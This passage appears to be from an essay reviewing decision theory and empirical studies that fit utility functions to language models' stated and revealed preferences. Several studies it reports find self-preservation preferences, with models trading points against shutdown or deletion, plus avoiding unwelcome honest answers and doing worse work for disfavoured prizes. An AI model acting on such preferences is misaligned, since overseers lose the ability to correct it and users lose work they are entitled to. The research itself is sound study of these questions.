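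The change in point of view is a more serious problem for an AI. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already become vampires and say it is wonderful. An AI could predict quite confidently from their reports that you would be glad you did it. But your friends are judging as vampires, and you may be horrified by the prospect of thinking as they do.

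De Font-Reaulx's two ways of describing V give different answers here. His definition is based on how she would judge the outcome on encountering it, which suggests using the vampire's enthusiasm. His formula starts from the values she has now and might give a large negative number. The two agree about the scorpion because finding one in the bedroom wouldn't change what anyone wants. If an experience would change what she wants, an AI could predict both judgements correctly and still not know which to act on.

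Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that later changes in a person's values are a special problem for theories of rational choice. She distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event, such as the birth of a child, from choices that transform the person in the act of choosing. She thinks only the second kind need a different approach. Even if she is right, a person must decide how much authority their present and future values should each have before a theory can tell them how to weigh those values.

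Some of these cases are more realistic than becoming a vampire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses people deciding whether to gain a sense, such as hearing, through surgery, sometimes on someone else's behalf. It also describes love as a gradual transformation. Smiling at a new acquaintance, having coffee and then having dinner together are each too small a step to change anyone's values. An AI that helped someone with each step could satisfy her preferences at the time and still help turn her into a person with very different ones.

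### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Standard decision theory starts with a complete list of possible outcomes, so it has no place for an outcome that a person has never thought of. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory of how someone's beliefs and utilities should change when she discovers that her list was incomplete.

Suppose Yusuf is considering a treatment for migraine. He thinks it has a 60% chance of curing him, with a utility of 1, and a 40% chance of doing nothing, with a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 0.6. Then he learns that it might destroy his sense of smell, which he had never considered, and he gives this a 10% chance. According to Karni and Vierø, the old probabilities should shrink in proportion, to 54% and 36%, so that a cure remains one and a half times as likely as no effect. The old utilities stay at 1 and 0.

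Yusuf still has to decide how bad it would be to lose his sense of smell. If losing it has a utility of −4, the treatment has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.4 = 0.14, and he should accept it. If losing it has a utility of −6, the expected utility is 0.54 − 0.6 = −0.06, and he should refuse. The theory allows either number. An AI that had learned his original utility function could keep using those utilities, but it would need other evidence to estimate the new one, such as how much he enjoys cooking.

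The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that the old probabilities shouldn't always shrink by the same proportion. Suppose you see your partner sneak into a friend's house and suspect that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests they may be planning a surprise party for you. This explanation should make you doubt the affair much more than it makes you doubt that they are ordinary friends.

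The utilities a person assigns to familiar outcomes may also change when she learns of a new one. Someone who is happy with a salary of £40,000 may feel differently about it after learning that her colleagues earn £60,000. An AI that assumed her attitudes would stay the same could misjudge outcomes she had considered carefully, as well as the new one.

In a later paper, Karni and Vierø allowed for people who expect to be surprised. Such people can give a probability and a utility to consequences they can't yet describe. Suppose Yusuf thinks a new drug has a 5% chance of doing something nobody has foreseen, and an expected utility of 0.6 otherwise. If the unforeseen consequences have a utility of s, the drug's expected utility is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05s = 0.57 + 0.05s. If he turns it down for a familiar drug with an expected utility of 0.5, then s must be below −1.4. An AI could learn from such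 choices how wary he is of unknown side effects, and use this to decide how much testing a new drug needs before recommending it to him.

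## Tests of utility functions fitted to language models

Language models are useful for testing the method of fitting utility functions to stated preferences. A model can compare pairs of outcomes hundreds of thousands of times, with no memory of its earlier answers, whereas Yusuf would tire of questions about migraine drugs long before anyone could fit a detailed utility function to his answers. Researchers can then give the model a task and see whether it acts on the preferences it stated.

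In these tests, researchers measure the model's own preferences, whereas in the Deep Value Benchmark models had to predict an invented user's choices. The results don't transfer directly to people, because language models learn from text by millions of authors, developers then train them to respond in particular ways, and the models never use the items they choose between, such as a coffee mug or a sofa. But the method is the same for people, so its weaknesses in models are worth looking for in people too. If a function can predict a model's answers but not its actions, a function that fits a person's answers well may also fail to predict that person's actions.

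### Comparing 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked 23 language models to compare 500 outcomes. These included receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000, physicists discovering a new particle, and the model stopping an attempt to shut it down. Each question described two outcomes and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options half the time, in case a model favoured whichever came first. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about a sample of roughly 9,000.

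They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ, which measures how much the utility varies from one answer to the next. The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ again converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose the mug has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.6, and the $5,000 has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the model should choose the money 84% of the time. If both spreads were twice as large, it would do so only 69% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes the same amount of noise for every outcome, whereas a Thurstonian fit can show that a model answers erratically about one outcome in particular.

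Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in several ways. They tested the fitted utilities on answers left out of the fit, and the utilities predicted 92% of these for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for a simulated model that answered at random. They also measured how often preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, which happened less than 1% of the time for the largest models. Decisiveness, the average share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option, was 90% for GPT-4o and 59% for random answers. The random figure is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.

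All three measures improved with scale. The accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. The researchers could also read an outcome's utility fairly accurately from the internal activity of larger models. They concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of these values are alarming. For example, models that denied ranking one group's lives above another's gave answers that implied unequal exchange rates between those lives.

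These results are impressive, but parts of the set-up make a good fit easier to achieve. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are complete, but forcing the model to choose can hide gaps in those preferences. Many of the comparisons are also easy. A function that ranks saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt, will predict many answers correctly even if it is wrong about finer distinctions.

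### The same choice in a news article

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when it makes choices as part of a task. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models could reason briefly before choosing. They collected 20 answers for every pair in each setting, or 122,500 per model. They then fitted a separate utility function for each setting and fixed the utility of "no change" at zero so that they could compare ratios.

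The overall ranking hardly changed. The correlation between rankings from different settings averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order. But 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. World events such as nuclear war moved the least. Outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model's own survival moved more, and these outcomes matter most for judging whether a model is safe.

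The exchange rates were even less stable. The ratio of utilities for the median pair of outcomes differed by a factor of 2.47 between settings. The utility of saving a life relative to that of receiving a large sum of money varied by a factor of about 1.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it wrote a school essay, but in none when it wrote a news article. Some ratios shifted by a factor of more than 100, but this is less extreme than it sounds, because a ratio can become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

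Mazeika and colleagues had already checked that their results held when the question was translated into seven languages, reworded or preceded by irrelevant text. Trhlik and colleagues accept this, but found that changing the task matters more. In a related experiment, they asked Llama 3.3 70B which of two countries had, for example, the more interesting culture. Changing the task altered its choices significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words.

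A defender of fitted utilities can reply that a model writing a Reddit post may choose what a typical poster would say. Trhlik and colleagues concede that they can't tell a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. People's choices also depend on the setting. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt called the purchase a special treat rather than a normal purchase, and such cues affect human shoppers in the same way.

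This reply is enough to defend the claim that models have preferences, but not the claim that a single utility function represents them. As with Thoma's coffee and tea, we could restore consistency by including the setting in the description of each outcome. But then the utilities fitted to bare questions would only describe how the model answers such questions, and researchers would need new measurements for every kind of work it does.

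### Making an outcome better

If a model prefers a used car to a sofa, it should also prefer a new car to the sofa. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences follow this pattern. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write a set of seven versions of each, from worst to best, changing only one property, such as the depth of a recession. After people and a second language model checked the versions, 100 sets remained.

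The researchers then had each model compare every version with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. For each ladder and fixed outcome, this produced a curve showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome as it got better. A curve passed the test if it never fell. Across 16 configurations, which included some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When the same models compared two versions of one outcome directly, they chose the better version 97% of the time. A model could therefore choose a mild recession over a deep one, yet choose the deep one more often when each was compared with the same fixed outcome.

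Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. A defender of that work could reply that the test is very strict, since one changed answer out of 20 can make a whole curve fail, while a Thurstonian model allows for some noise. On average, a monotonic curve accounted for 93% of the variation in the models' choices, so the broad pattern was orderly.

The pass rate is also hard to interpret because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate (80%) but the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend (58%). Some of its curves may have passed because the improvement made no difference to its choices. That would be reasonable if the outcome was already far better than the alternative, but it could also mean the model ignored the improvement. At the other extreme, a model without training as an assistant passed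 only 10% of the time, although its curves were among the smoothest. The researchers scored this model by its probabilities instead of counting its answers, so even tiny dips probably counted as failures.

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with scale. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25% of the time, the middle version 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%. Because of the problems with the pass rate, these results are better evidence that reasoning helps than that scale does not help.

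Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, varied the strength of a consequence for the model itself. They had eight models play a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, whose strength ranged from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. A model with a preference against a penalty should give up the extra point once the penalty is severe enough.

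Only five of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions showed a clear and orderly trade-off. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points when the strength of deletion was 4 or lower and gave them up when it was 5 or higher. Claude Opus 4.1 gave them up at any strength of deletion above zero, but shutdown had no effect on its choices. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

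The lack of a trade-off is weak evidence against a utility function. The instructed goal was to maximise points, so a model that always picked 3 may have just been following instructions. A utility function can also give free time a utility of zero. The 22 combinations in which the choices changed irregularly as the stakes rose are stronger evidence against a utility function, although some of the changes were small.

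### Working harder for a preferred outcome

Mazeika and colleagues looked for a link between utilities and behaviour by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. Larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility, but these answers are only statements about what a model would do.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when doing so would bring about an outcome they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people from a certain country, saving animals or adopting a policy. These utilities predicted 94% of the answers they had left out of the fitting.

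Next, the researchers entered the models in imaginary competitions. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt said that if a model's work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version this came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which piece was better without knowing what was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, and measured how often the work with the change beat the work without it, leaving out ties:

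| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The prospect of a preferred outcome didn't reliably improve the models' work, even though they could clearly have done better. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

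The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did worse work when the prize was harmful, so they were responding to the stated consequences in some way. The worse work could be a learned reaction to harmful requests, and Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes partly because developers had probably trained models to oppose them.

Preferring an outcome doesn't always mean working harder for it. A conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Stated preferences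 may therefore influence a model's advice, or how long it keeps working, without improving the quality of its work.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Another way to connect preferences with behaviour is to make models carry out what they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. This is closer to economists' idea of revealed preference than comparing imaginary outcomes is, though the only thing at stake for the model is which task it does.

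The models had clear preferences. Given a choice between a task and a version twice as long, they picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that, all else equal, a model would choose the more comfortable question about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that developers had no obvious reason to train some of these preferences into their models.

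The study partly supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more coherent preferences. When models chose which questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. This weakened to −0.60 when the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured an option because of its position. When models chose between tasks from different occupations, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues argue for keeping the excluded models because preferences that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. This is a fair description of the models' choices, but if those models are kept, part of the improvement may come from capable models being less affected by the order.

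Wang and colleagues didn't test whether utilities fitted to stated comparisons predicted which tasks the models chose. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave three models 15 sets of one-off choices about sharing money and protecting the environment, mostly adapted from tests that economists and psychologists use on people. The models also played three games with a partner whose strategy they knew. For both the tests and the games, the researchers fitted a utility function with terms for the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them and the effect on the environment.

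A behavioural model was fitted together with the utility function, because a selfish-looking move can have other causes. A player who contributes little to a shared fund may not care about her partner, or may not have thought about later rounds. The behavioural model therefore allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional random choices.

In one game, each player can keep tokens or put them into a shared fund. Suppose each token in the fund returns 0.5 tokens to the player who contributed it and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing a token then costs the player 0.5 and gives the partner 0.8. If we ignore inequality and the environment, a player who cares equally about both of them values this at

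0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15,

so she should contribute. A player who cares only about her own earnings loses 0.5 and should keep the token. On the tests, all three models seemed to care about equally for themselves and their partners. In the games, they seemed to care almost entirely about themselves. Utility functions fitted to the tests also predicted lower earnings for the models than they actually made in the final rounds of all three games.

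The functions fitted to one game helped predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour in the games was not arbitrary. They may have treated each game as something to win, much as the models in Trhlik and colleagues' study adapted to writing a news article. In that case, both sets of utilities could be accurate for the settings where the researchers measured them, but neither would show what the models prefer in general.

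Abels and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and tested whether the fitted functions recovered them, a check that would be nearly impossible with people. The correlation between the intended and estimated weights was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games and 0.83 on the tests. This is encouraging for the method, but its accuracy depended on the game. When the models were told to care only about the environment, its weight should have been 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss but 0.42 in a game about harvesting a shared resource. Either the models followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the fit did not fully separate concern for the environment from self-interest, since harvesting less can protect both the resource and a player's own earnings.
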